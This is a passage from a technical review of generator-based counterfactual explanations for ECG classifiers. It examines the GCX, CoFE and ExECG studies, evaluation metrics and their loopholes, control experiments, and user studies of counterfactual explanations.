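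Jang and colleagues measured this ST depression indirectly, by the slope of a line from the start of the P wave to the end of the QRS complex. This slope also depends on the timing of the P wave. For example, if the voltage is 0.1 mV lower at the end of the QRS complex than at the start of the P wave, and the two points are 250 ms apart, the slope is −0.4 mV per second. If the PR interval were 50 ms longer, the same ST depression would give a slope of −0.33 mV per second.

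The PR interval also lengthened, both when predicted potassium rose and when it fell, according to the discussion in the GCX preprint. Jang and colleagues consider both changes consistent with medical knowledge. The effect of a long PR interval on the model's prediction may depend on the T wave, or the lengthening may be a reconstruction error. PR intervals for the reconstructions would help to distinguish these explanations, but the main text does not report them. The statistical tests for lower potassium covered the T wave, the P wave and the slope, but not the PR interval.

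As the model's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose, the P waves in the generated ECGs faded and the rhythm became irregular. The saliency map for the same model highlighted the P wave but not the rhythm.

The shape of the QRS complex also began to vary from beat to beat. Jang and colleagues present this as part of the "irregularly irregular" pattern of atrial fibrillation, but that phrase normally refers to the timing of the beats. In the later ExECG paper, Jang and Jo are more cautious about the extra variability in their example. This caution seems safer, because a generator that draws irregular rhythms poorly would also be expected to produce an unstable QRS shape.

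#### Signs of high potassium that did not appear

High potassium can also slow the heart and block conduction of its electrical signal, but GCX's counterfactuals showed neither slow rhythms nor conduction disturbances. Jang and colleagues suggest that more varied training data and a model that generalizes better might overcome this.

At least three explanations are possible, with different consequences for a hospital. The generator may be unable to produce such rhythms. The model may not associate them with high potassium. Or the search may have raised the prediction by enlarging the T wave, so that no change in rhythm was needed.

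Two other results bear on the question for slow rhythms. Counterfactuals for the RR-interval model had longer gaps between beats, so the generator can slow the heart to some extent, assuming that Jang and colleagues used the same generator throughout. Jang and Jo also examined a potassium model in ExECG with TCAV, which compares the model's internal activations for ECGs with and without a labelled concept, such as bradycardia (a slow heart rate), and finds the direction in which they differ. The score is the share of ECGs for which a small move in that direction raises the model's output, so 0.5 corresponds to chance. "T-wave abnormal" scored clearly above 0.5, but bradycardia stayed close to 0.5.

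Together, these results make it more likely that the potassium model relies little on heart rate than that the generator can't change it. But they come from two separately trained models, and a slower version of a normal rhythm differs from the abnormal slow rhythms of severely high potassium. Neither result concerns conduction disturbances, which remain unexplained.

A more direct test would check the model's potassium estimates on real recordings from patients who have both high potassium and a slow rhythm. If the model underestimates potassium in these patients, the missing sign in the counterfactuals reflects a weakness in the model that could affect care. If its estimates are accurate, the search or the generator is the more likely cause.

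### How large the changes were

The main text on GCX mostly gives the direction of each change. In CoFE, Jang and colleagues report the average sizes of the changes for 1,000 randomly chosen MIMIC-IV recordings, each paired with a counterfactual that raises the model's output.

| Model | Feature | Original | Counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | P-wave height | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV | −0.05 mV (about −56%) |
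| Atrial fibrillation | Variability of RR intervals | 46.17 ms | 85.44 ms | +39.27 ms (+85%) |
| Potassium | T-wave height | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV | +0.40 mV (+222%) |
| Potassium | QRS duration | 95.84 ms | 121.98 ms | +26.14 ms (+27%) |

All four changes are in the expected direction, and a cardiologist could see them. On standard ECG paper, the average T wave grows from 1.8 to 5.8 mm, and the average QRS duration goes from normal to clearly abnormal. A search on the raw signal, by contrast, tends to find patterns that are invisible.

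The averages may hide large differences between patients. The average would have fallen from 0.09 to 0.04 mV if the P wave had shrunk by 56% in every recording, but also if it had vanished in 56% of the recordings and stayed the same in the rest. In the first case, the method gives similar explanations for every patient. In the second, nearly half of the counterfactuals raise the model's output without changing the P wave. The CoFE paper gives no standard deviations that would help distinguish these cases.

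The p-values don't help either, because the paper gives each of them only as "<0.05". If the change in P-wave height had a standard deviation of 0.05 mV, an average change of just 0.003 mV across 1,000 pairs, or 0.03 mm on a printed ECG, would reach that threshold. The sizes of the changes in the table are therefore much better evidence than the significance tests.

The paper also doesn't report the model's average outputs before and after the search. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the extra 0.40 mV of T-wave height raised the predicted potassium by 0.5 or by 3 mmol/L, so the table doesn't show how sensitive the model is. The paper also omits how many counterfactuals reached their target, and it gives no PR intervals for the potassium model, although GCX had found a change in them.

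Randomly chosen hospital recordings are likely to include some from patients who already have atrial fibrillation, and Jang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these patients. Such patients' P waves are already absent and their rhythm is already irregular, so including them would make the average changes smaller than those for patients in normal rhythm.

#### An unclear training set

Jang and colleagues write that both of CoFE's models were trained on 12-lead recordings, but the dataset they cite for the atrial fibrillation model, from the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, contains short single-lead recordings. They may have adapted the data in a way the paper doesn't describe, or cited the wrong dataset.

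If the network never received twelve different leads during training, its response to differences between them could be arbitrary. A counterfactual that changes V1 might then alter the output for reasons unrelated to what the network learned about atrial fibrillation.

The atrial fibrillation models in the three papers were trained on different data: PTB-XL for GCX, the 2017 challenge for CoFE (if the citation is correct), and both PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV for ExECG. In all three papers, a higher output went with weaker P waves and a less regular rhythm. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of one dataset. However, all three papers use a StyleGAN generator for ECGs, and entanglement in the generator could make the two signs appear together even if a model responded to only one.

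### Two cases from ExECG

The ExECG paper presents one counterfactual for each of two models. In the atrial fibrillation example, the predicted probability rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712, a change of about 8.8 in the logit. A recording that started at 0.2 would need a change of only 2.6 to reach the same probability. The large change this search required may be one reason for the extra irregularity.

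It is not entirely clear what was irregular. The caption describes the irregular RR intervals as characteristic of atrial fibrillation, while the main text refers to "peak-to-peak variability" that is not directly attributable to the disease. These statements contradict each other if the variability is in the time between peaks, which is the RR interval, but they are compatible if it is in the height of the waves.

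Jang and Jo also applied TCAV to this model. The concept "atrial fibrillation" scored above 0.5 in every layer they tested, while "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) scored lower. This adds little to the counterfactual, because a model trained to detect atrial fibrillation should respond to examples of it regardless of which signs of the condition it uses.

#### A longer PR interval

In the potassium case, the T wave became more peaked, the QRS complex widened and the P wave moved earlier, which lengthened the PR interval. Jang and Jo compared these changes with maps from six saliency methods. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain saliency map emphasized the T wave. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ marked a broad region covering the QRS complex and the T wave, and Guided Grad-CAM marked many regions. None of the maps made the change in the PR interval apparent.

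Jang and Jo conclude that counterfactuals can reveal clinically meaningful changes that saliency maps miss. In the example, the counterfactual moved the P wave, a change that no map displayed. But if the model were sensitive to the P wave's position, one might expect at least some maps to mark the wave clearly. Perhaps the model ignores its position, and the generator moved the wave only because long PR intervals often accompany tall T waves in the training data. Moving the P wave alone and running the model again would show whether its position affects the output.

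The prediction for this case rises from 0.005 to 0.5395 in the paper's text, but from 0.33 to 0.60 in the caption. The paper states that the model returns potassium in mEq/L, but all four values are too low for a living patient. They are presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, as in CoFE.

The discrepancy could change the meaning of the example. If 0 stands for 2 mmol/L and 1 for 8 mmol/L, the text would describe a rise from 2.0 to 5.2 mmol/L, from dangerously low potassium to near the top of the normal range. A taller T wave could then mean that the sign of low potassium had disappeared. The caption would describe a rise from 4.0 to 5.6 mmol/L, from normal to slightly high, and only then would the counterfactual show what the model associates with high potassium.

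### A heart-failure model without a textbook answer

Atrial fibrillation and high potassium have familiar ECG signs. Staff at the same company and their hospital colleagues have also applied GCX to a less obvious case, the weakly pumping left ventricle that some patients with left bundle branch block have. In this block, the electrical signal reaches the left ventricle late, which widens the QRS complex and makes the weak pumping hard to recognize on an ECG.

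Lee and colleagues tested four models for this task on 1,334 ECGs from 468 patients at a hospital whose recordings they had not used in training. They defined a weak ventricle as one that pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Their general model, trained on 364,845 ECGs of all kinds, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.899. A version trained further on patients with the block reached 0.903, but the difference was not statistically significant.

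They then used GCX to raise the predicted risk for one typical heartbeat from one recording. The results section reports taller R waves, shallower or narrower S waves (the downward deflections after the R wave), and larger T waves in leads V4 to V6, but the figure caption and discussion emphasize a longer QRS complex, a longer QT interval after correction for heart rate, and a change in the shape of the T wave. All of these changes could occur in one heartbeat, although a narrower S wave would, if anything, shorten the QRS complex. The two descriptions would lead a doctor to look for different things.

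As a check, Lee and colleagues correlated eight standard ECG measurements with the model's score across the external recordings. Longer QRS and corrected QT intervals were associated with higher scores. This is consistent with the caption, but it cannot support the account in the results section, because the eight measurements did not include R-wave height or S-wave shape.

It is also weak support for the caption. The QRS complex lasted an average of 165 ms in patients with a weak ventricle and 149 ms in the others, so almost any accurate model would give higher scores to patients with longer QRS complexes, even if it relied on a different sign of the same disease. A single heartbeat can suggest a hypothesis, but repeating the analysis in several hundred patients would show whether the same changes keep appearing.

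### What other groups have found

The GCX preprint has seven authors. One founded Medical AI, a company that develops ECG models commercially, and the other six are its employees. Everyone who wrote the CoFE and ExECG papers also works there. Independent confirmation would be valuable, though these ties don't make the results wrong. No outside group appears to have published a replication of GCX.

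Lee and colleagues, who are also from the original team, presented GCX at a European Society of Cardiology meeting in November 2025, and a journal published their abstract in January 2026. The abstract isn't an independent replication, since it comes from the same team and describes the same kinds of model, trained on the same two collections. It gives a stricter significance level of p < 0.01.

Other groups have built related systems but have not tested GCX. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* uses a variational autoencoder, as does *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, by Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues. Both papers support the general idea that a generator can show how an ECG model behaves, but they cannot confirm the changes in P waves or T waves that the Seoul group measured.

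#### Whether one explanation applies to other patients

Li and colleagues tested whether the change that explains one prediction also works for others, a test that the GCX, CoFE and ExECG papers do not report. They took normal ECGs that a classifier had mistaken for one of six abnormalities, and used UniCoMTE to find a small set of replacement segments that corrected one such error. They then made the same replacements in other recordings with the same error.

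The replacements corrected between 43% and 58% of these recordings, depending on the diagnosis. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the classifier makes similar mistakes for similar reasons. The lowest figure, for atrial fibrillation, comes from only eight recordings. Li and colleagues also did not compare the replacements with randomly chosen pieces of normal ECGs, which might correct some errors simply by making any recording look more normal.

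A similar test for GCX could take the difference between two latent codes from one patient, w_N − w₀, and add it to other patients' codes. If the potassium prediction rose for most of them, and the T wave grew each time, the change would describe the model's general behavior. If it worked only for the original patient, the counterfactual would be a much narrower finding about the model.

#### Whether the results depend on one training run

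The Seoul group compares its counterfactuals mainly with saliency maps, which also have weaknesses. *Signal or noise?* examined ECG models that differed only in their random seed. All the models performed well, but the correlation between their saliency maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognizing normal rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter.

The study suggests that training can lead to different but equally accurate internal solutions. If so, some of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the maps, and counterfactuals might vary just as much. The GCX and CoFE papers do not report comparing counterfactuals across such models. CoFE's average T-wave change of 0.40 mV describes one trained potassium model, and another with the same accuracy might rely more on the QRS complex.

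Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a systematic review of 45 studies that found explainable AI for ECGs to be fragmented and not validated well enough for clinical use. They also report that clinicians tend to find saliency maps somewhat reassuring but seldom change a patient's treatment because of them. The Seoul group has not published a trial with clinicians, so it is unknown whether counterfactual ECGs would do better.

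An outside group could now repeat much of the work. PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV are available to researchers, and Jang and Jo state that ExECG's repository includes the code and models needed to reproduce their experiments. The group would have to replace the proprietary measurement program with one that others can inspect. It could then train each model several times and report how much the change in each feature varies between runs, including features that should have stayed the same.

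## Testing whether a counterfactual can be trusted

Researchers usually score counterfactuals on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Some also score stability, which is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. These scores identify many bad counterfactuals, but a counterfactual can do well on all of them and still include a change that doesn't affect the ECG model's output. Finding out which changes do affect it takes separate experiments.

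### The usual scores and how a method can game them

In the formulas below, n is the number of voltages in a recording x, N is the number of recordings tested, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The validity rate is the share of counterfactuals that reach the target:

V = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′) reaches the target]

An easy target raises validity. If the target is a probability above 0.5, a counterfactual that reaches 0.51 counts as much as one that reaches 0.99. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that the CONFETTI method had high validity but low confidence, so its counterfactuals lay close to the decision boundary. Leaving out recordings for which the search failed also raises validity. A study should therefore also report the classifier's average output for the counterfactuals and the number of recordings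 left out.

The usual measures of proximity are the average absolute difference and the root-mean-square difference between the two signals:

d₁ = (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|,  d₂ = √((1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Faint noise spread over the whole recording scores very well on both, and so does a search that stops too early. Kostrzewa and colleagues tested several methods on CBF, an artificial dataset of three simple shapes. M-CELS changed the series by a total of only 1.50, compared with 9.87 for their own method, but just 23% of its counterfactuals reached the target, while all of theirs did.

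With a generator, one can also measure the distance between latent codes, ‖w_N − w₀‖. This depends on the generator's units. If a developer halves every latent number and doubles it again inside the generator, the signals stay the same but the distance halves. The adjustment used earlier to spot unusual codes, which relies on their covariance matrix S, closes this loophole:

d_w = √((w_N − w₀)ᵀS⁻¹(w_N − w₀))

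Sparsity is the share of voltages that change by more than a threshold τ:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| > τ]

*TriShGAN* (2025), which describes a GAN for multichannel series, counts every changed value, so τ is zero. A generator that redraws the whole recording would then nearly always score 1. Raising τ improves the score but can hide real changes. With τ = 0.1 mV, erasing a P wave 0.09 mV high would count as no change.

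Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, measure sparsity over named attributes of an image instead of pixels. If Δ lists the change in each attribute, their score is

1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

where the average leaves out the largest change. A score of 1 means that only one attribute changed. This would suit ECGs, because a new rhythm alters most of the voltages but few named features. However, a researcher could improve the score by leaving an awkward side effect off the list.

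For plausibility, many studies use the average distance to the k nearest real signals of the target class:

p = (1/k) Σⱼ d(x′, xⱼ)

An exact copy of a training recording gets a perfect score for k = 1, even though it is another patient's ECG. Seifi and colleagues set a generous distance limit for plausibility, at the 90th percentile of the distances between pairs of training signals.

An autoencoder A gives another score, based on how much worse it rebuilds the counterfactual than the original:

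max(0, ‖x′ − A(x′)‖ − ‖x − A(x)‖) / e_max

where e_max is the largest error on the training data. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, use a score of this kind. (Their printed formula has a minimum instead of a maximum, but their positive results imply the maximum.) They measure the increase because penalizing the error itself could push an unusual original towards a typical signal with a different meaning. This score also has a weakness, because autoencoders tend to rebuild simple signals well, so an overly smooth trace can pass.

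Stability compares the counterfactuals c(x) and c(x + ε) for a recording with and without slight noise ε:

‖c(x + ε) − c(x)‖ / ‖ε‖

A GAN with mode collapse, which returns the same signal for every patient, scores a perfect zero. Another test adds noise to the counterfactual and checks whether the model still assigns it to the target class. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to pass this test, look realistic, and differ from the original in the direction to which the model responds most strongly. Random noise is a weak test, though, because Han and colleagues' adversarial ECG kept its wrong diagnosis in all 1,000 noisy versions.

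### Comparisons with the CFTS library

CFTS, the open-source library that Schlegel and Seidl published with their 2026 survey, provides about two dozen counterfactual methods for time series through one interface. Its measures cover the five categories above and diversity, which is how much several counterfactuals for the same input differ. In Schlegel and Seidl's tests, evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained gradient searches could change more than 70% of the time points by very small amounts.

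In their survey, Schlegel and Seidl rate methods that search a latent space high on validity, coherence over time and realism, and medium on sparsity. They rate methods that search the raw signal low on sparsity and low to medium on realism. These ratings are their judgments from reading the literature, not measurements.

Jutte and colleagues compared ConceptCF, their own evolutionary method, with four methods run in CFTS and a fifth, TSEvo, run in another library. ConceptCF changes properties of a whole series, such as its trend or scale. The table shows their results for the single heartbeats of ECG200, where every counterfactual changed the class. Confidence is the classifier's probability for the new class, and lower is better in the other columns.

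| Method | Confidence | Root-mean-square distance | Share of units changed | Increase in outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 0.899 | 0.068 | 1.000 | 0.913 |
| Native Guide | 0.664 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.738 |
| TSEvo | 0.500 | 0.374 | 0.264 | 0.879 |
| Glacier | 0.986 | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.524 |
| Sub-SpaCE | 0.998 | 0.365 | 0.475 | 1.295 |
| ConceptCF | 0.857 | 0.316 | 0.200 | 0.623 |

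The Wachter search looks excellent when judged only by validity, confidence and distance, but this kind of search is prone to adversarial patterns. TSEvo's counterfactuals lie right on the decision boundary, with an average confidence of 0.500.

The figures for units changed are not comparable because the methods define a unit differently. A unit is a property such as scale in ConceptCF, a stretch of the signal in Native Guide and Sub-SpaCE, and a single time point in the others. Changing only the scale of a series therefore counts as one unit in ConceptCF, even though it moves nearly every time point.

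The outlier scores favour Glacier because it searches the latent space of the same autoencoder that calculates the score. ConceptCF also lowers this score during its search. Sub-SpaCE used the autoencoder too and still came last, so using it does not guarantee a good score.

Results for the same method also differ between papers. Jutte and colleagues found that all of Glacier's counterfactuals for CBF were valid, but Kostrzewa and colleagues found that only 36% were. The set-ups differed, and Jutte and colleagues had turned off the setting that stops a search early. A ranking from one paper may therefore not hold for another classifier.

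CFTS's general measures also leave out rules specific to ECGs. A study of 12-lead recordings would need to add checks on the lead equations and on the PR, QRS and QT intervals.

### When the generator adds a change that the model ignores

Suppose an ECG model predicts potassium from the height of the T wave, T, and nothing else:

f = 3.3 + 5T mmol/L

Suppose also that the generator learned from patients in whom tall T waves and wide QRS complexes often occur together. One of its latent directions therefore changes both. Moving a distance a in that direction gives

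T = 0.18 + 0.40a mV

QRS duration = 96 + 26a ms

The formulas are invented, but at a = 1 they match the average changes that Jang and colleagues reported for CoFE's potassium model. The predicted potassium rises from 4.2 to 6.2 mmol/L, and the counterfactual has a taller T wave and a wider QRS complex. Both are textbook signs of high potassium, so a cardiologist would naturally conclude that the model uses both features.

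A paired t-test would seem to confirm this. If the changes in QRS duration have a standard deviation of 20 ms across 1,000 pairs, then

t = 26 / (20/√1000) = 41

Any t above about 1.96 gives p < 0.05, so the smallest average change that counts as significant is

1.96/√1000 = 0.062 standard deviations

In this example that is 1.2 ms, less than a third of the time between two samples at 250 Hz. The test shows that the generator widened the QRS complexes, but not whether the model responded. Adding more pairs makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 pairs even a change of 0.02 standard deviations would be statistically significant.

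A more flexible generator does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose it has another latent number, b, that raises the T wave by the same amount and leaves the QRS complex alone:

T = 0.18 + 0.40(a + b) mV

QRS duration = 96 + 26a ms

The search could now reach 6.2 mmol/L by changing b alone. But a and b have the same effect on the prediction, so gradient descent raises them equally. It arrives at a = b = 0.5, with a QRS complex 13 ms wider than before. A penalty on latent distance gives the same result, because raising both a and b by 0.5 covers a distance of 0.71, while raising b alone by 1 covers a distance of 1.

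Changing each feature separately gives the right answer:

| Signal | T wave (mV) | QRS complex (ms) | Predicted potassium (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 96 | 4.2 |
| Both changed | 0.58 | 122 | 6.2 |
| T wave only | 0.58 | 96 | 6.2 |
| QRS complex only | 0.18 | 122 | 4.2 |

All four signals are necessary because features can interact. A model might respond to a wide QRS complex only when the T wave is also tall, in which case widening the QRS complex alone would have no effect. The interaction is

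f(both) − f(T only) − f(QRS only) + f(original)

It is zero in this example. If it were clearly different from zero, the effect of one feature would depend on the other.

### When the generator cannot show what the model uses

The opposite failure is harder to notice, because nothing in the counterfactual looks wrong. Suppose most of the high-potassium recordings in a training set came from a ward whose ECG machine leaves a faint mains hum. The model learns the logit

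z = −2 + 4h + t

where h is 1 if the hum is present and 0 if it is not, and t is the height of the T wave in standard deviations above average. For a patient with an average T wave and no hum, the probability of high potassium is 0.12. Adding the hum would raise it to 0.88.

If the generator cannot produce the hum, no latent number changes h, so the gradient does not reflect it. The search can only raise the T wave, which has to grow by four standard deviations to have the same effect. The resulting counterfactual looks like a textbook case of high potassium. It correctly shows that the model responds to the T wave, but it omits the hum, which matters far more to the model's output.

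When a recording contains the hum and has an average T wave, the model gives the original a probability of 0.88 and the generator's reconstruction 0.12. This gap suggests that the model uses something the generator fails to reproduce, but a study that discards badly reconstructed recordings would miss it. To test for this, a user can take the part that the generator missed, x − G(E(x)), and add it to the reconstruction of a recording without the hum. If the probability jumps, the missing part contains something the model uses. It may also contain remnants of slightly misplaced QRS complexes, so the user should repeat the test with the missing parts of recordings that have no hum for comparison.

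Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) note in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* that GANs with an encoder may ignore small or uncommon details, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. They therefore added two networks to the generator's training, one that outlines the anatomy and one that detects foreign objects, and penalized reconstructions that lost either. An ECG generator could use a detector of pacemaker spikes in the same way, but this approach only protects details that somebody thought of in advance.

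The example also shows why plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) defines a faithful counterfactual as a draw from what the model has learned about the target class:

x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

where θ stands for the model's weights and y⁺ for the target class. For the model in the example, a faithful counterfactual would usually contain the hum, whether or not hum has anything to do with potassium. Bender and colleagues likewise consider a poor-quality image that exposes the features a model uses more valuable than a beautiful one that does not.

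### Control experiments

Several experiments can separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's. Each misses different problems, so it makes sense to run more than one.

#### Changing one feature alone

A program can scale the T waves in eight leads, calculate the other four leads, and run the ECG model on the result. Repeating this with several scaling factors shows how the output depends on T-wave height. Cutting and stretching a trace can leave small faults, so the program should also make a sham edit, such as stretching a segment and then restoring its original length. If the sham edit changes the output too, the model is responding to the editing.

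In *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a user selects one structure in a magnetic resonance image of the heart, such as the muscle of the left ventricle, and the program replaces it with the same structure from another patient. The rest of the image stays the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the replacement. Two medical experts found this helpful for judging how much each structure influenced the model, but they doubted that the combined hearts were clinically plausible, because the parts of a heart depend on one another.

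The same objection applies to an ECG in which only the QRS complex has changed. Such a signal is useful for testing a model but may be a poor example to show a cardiologist. A model may also respond oddly to a combination of features that was absent from its training data.

Testing many recordings gives a general result. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, calculate two scores for attributes of faces. Sufficiency is roughly how often adding an attribute produces an output, and necessity is roughly how often removing the attribute removes the output. They make these edits with an existing generator, so entanglement could affect the scores unless each edit changes only one attribute.

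#### Models with known or planted cues

If researchers already know what a model uses, they can check whether the explanation shows it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls one version of this test the white-box check, in which researchers apply the explanation method to a transparent model as if the model were a black box.

Jang and colleagues' six models of single ECG measurements serve a similar purpose and could also help measure entanglement. Suppose that counterfactuals for the T-wave model widen the QRS complex by 24 ms for every 0.40 mV of T-wave growth. Then only about 2 of the 26 ms of QRS widening in the potassium counterfactuals would need another explanation. But these six models cannot reveal a blind spot, because a good generator can produce all six features.

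For that, researchers have to plant a cue. Bender and colleagues did so in three sets of images:

- They added a small copyright tag to photographs of faces, mostly smiling ones or mostly unsmiling ones, so that the tag correlated with the label.
- They generated pictures of a square on a background and linked the brightness of the two. The classifier was supposed to judge the square but learned to rely on the background.
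- They selected tissue samples so that all the cancerous ones came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

They then measured how many predictions each counterfactual method changed. To find out whether a change worked only on one set of weights, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier and tested the same counterfactuals on it:

non-adversarial rate = changes that also work on the imitator / all successful changes

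Finally, a simulated user with perfect knowledge of the planted cue used the counterfactuals to propose corrections to the training data. The last column of the table gives the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining. DiME is a guided diffusion method, and SCE, Bender and colleagues' own method, also uses a diffusion model.

| Planted cue | Method | Predictions changed | Non-adversarial rate | Errors removed |
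|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Background brightness | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| Background brightness | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| Hospital | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

With the copyright tag, DiME changed nearly nine in ten predictions, but about seven in eight of those changes failed on the imitator. Using a generator therefore doesn't guarantee that changes aren't adversarial, but it does help. When Bender and colleagues removed the generator from SCE, SCE's non-adversarial rate for background brightness fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

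The comparison somewhat favours SCE. SCE searches with the gradients of a smoothed model that imitates the classifier, so its changes are likely to work on another model that imitates the classifier. The drop in errors after retraining is better evidence, although a real user would not know the cue perfectly.

To test a counterfactual method on ECGs, researchers could add a faint hum to every high-potassium recording in a training set. They would first have to confirm that the model learned to use the hum, by checking that its accuracy falls when they remove it. If accuracy falls but the counterfactuals never show a hum, the method has missed a feature the model uses.

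#### A randomized model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) popularized a simple test of explanations for image classifiers. The researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and regenerates the explanation. If the explanation looks much the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. In a variant of the test, the researcher trains the model on shuffled labels. The paper warns that judging explanations by eye can favour methods that produce compelling pictures but are insensitive to the model.

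*Signal or noise?* applied the test to 12 saliency methods on an atrial fibrillation model, randomizing the network layer by layer. The correlation with the original maps fell to almost zero for most methods, but not for plain saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, so part of those maps came from something other than the learned weights. The study did not include generated counterfactuals. Their reliability, according to the paper, depends on the quality of the generator.

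Repeating the counterfactual search with the classifier's weights randomized shows which parts of an ECG the generator changes most readily. T waves are large, so they may change under almost any gradient. If they grow as much with random weights as with trained ones, their growth is not evidence about the trained classifier. The search may never reach the target with random weights, so researchers should compare the signals after the same number of updates.

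The 2022 review describes passing this test as necessary but not sufficient. For example, randomizing the model that uses only the T wave would change the counterfactuals, so the method would pass even though it had wrongly widened the QRS complex.

Another useful control is to train the generator without the classifier. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that convert images between two classes, to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays showing pneumonia and back. When trained on the labels alone, the CycleGAN changed the classifier's answer for 37.75% of the test images, compared with 94.68% when the training included a loss term for the classifier's output. An image converted towards the other diagnosis may therefore still lack the features the classifier responds to.

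#### A second generator

If one generator's counterfactual includes a wide QRS complex and another's doesn't, the wide complex probably isn't essential to the classifier's output. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence that a change is essential, because two generators trained on similar patients can both learn that tall T waves and wide QRS complexes go together, and both will then add the same unnecessary change. Training one of them on recordings in which the two features are less closely linked would help.

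A more expressive generator can also raise measured faithfulness while making the measurement less meaningful. *GRAIL* (2026) gives this warning in describing an explanation method for time series with three interchangeable generators, one of them a diffusion model.

It therefore tests the generator directly, by checking how often real values fall within the ranges the generator predicts. If the generator gives a 10% chance that a value lies below a certain level, about 10% of real values should lie below it. The distance from perfect agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. The generator was badly calibrated on the data where its explanations scored as most faithful.

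#### An independent classifier

Adversarial changes tend to work on one particular model, so another classifier can help to expose them. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee of classifiers, o, trained on the same data. It calculates two scores:

oracle score = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′) = o(x′)]

oracle target accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[o(x′) = target]

A method can get a good oracle score, but not a good target accuracy, by changing nothing, because the classifiers usually agree on the original inputs.

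*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that tiny, adversarial-like changes often did well on common measures, while an oracle scored realistic changes higher. But it cautions that the result may reveal more about the oracle than about the model. If an ECG model relies on mains hum and the oracle doesn't, a faithful counterfactual that adds hum will fail the oracle's test. An imitator like the one Bender and colleagues used is better here because it should inherit the model's reliance on the hum. If all the classifiers learned the same flaw from the same data, their agreement on a counterfactual proves little.

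The 2021 paper also proposes tracking the outputs of classifiers for other labels. In the potassium example, the wider QRS complex might change the output of a classifier for bundle branch block. This would show that the counterfactual changed more than the T wave, but not whether the wider QRS complex affected the potassium model's output.

### What users gain from counterfactuals

Mertes and colleagues ran the most detailed user study. They recruited 122 people online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for a pneumonia classifier: counterfactual X-rays, LIME saliency maps, or LRP saliency maps. A slider blended the original X-ray into the explanation. Participants had to predict the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays, chosen so that the classifier misclassified about half.

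The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where about 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Outcome | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |
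| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The first row probably overstates the gain in understanding. A counterfactual shows the opposite of the classifier's answer, so if the lungs became clearer as the slider moved, the classifier had presumably answered "pneumonia". Participants couldn't infer the answer this way from the saliency maps. The participants' written descriptions are better evidence. Those who saw counterfactuals more often mentioned cloudiness in the lungs, the sign the classifier had learned, while those who saw saliency maps often named irrelevant organs.

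The classifier was wrong about half the images shown, so more trust in it is not clearly a benefit. Participants also became more confident that they could detect pneumonia, but this doesn't show that they got better at it. Mertes and colleagues note that their method exaggerates the signs of disease, which may help beginners and put off experts. They expect its advantage to be greatest for textures such as cloudy lungs. ECGs have no comparable texture, so the result may not apply to them.

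Evidence from radiologists is more limited. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) animates the change from an X-ray to its counterfactual. One reader in its study found the animations more intuitive than saliency maps, and for most conditions they made the reader more confident that the model was using the right feature. The animations also revealed odd behaviour. For example, the model correctly predicted a mass in some X-rays but seemed to miss large masses in them.

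*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested the same method on predictions, half of which were false positives. Radiologists saw each prediction once with saliency maps and once with a counterfactual. Counterfactuals made them more confident in the correct predictions and had no significant effect on their confidence in the false ones. This is the desired pattern, but the study measured confidence, and a non-significant result does not rule out a harmful effect.

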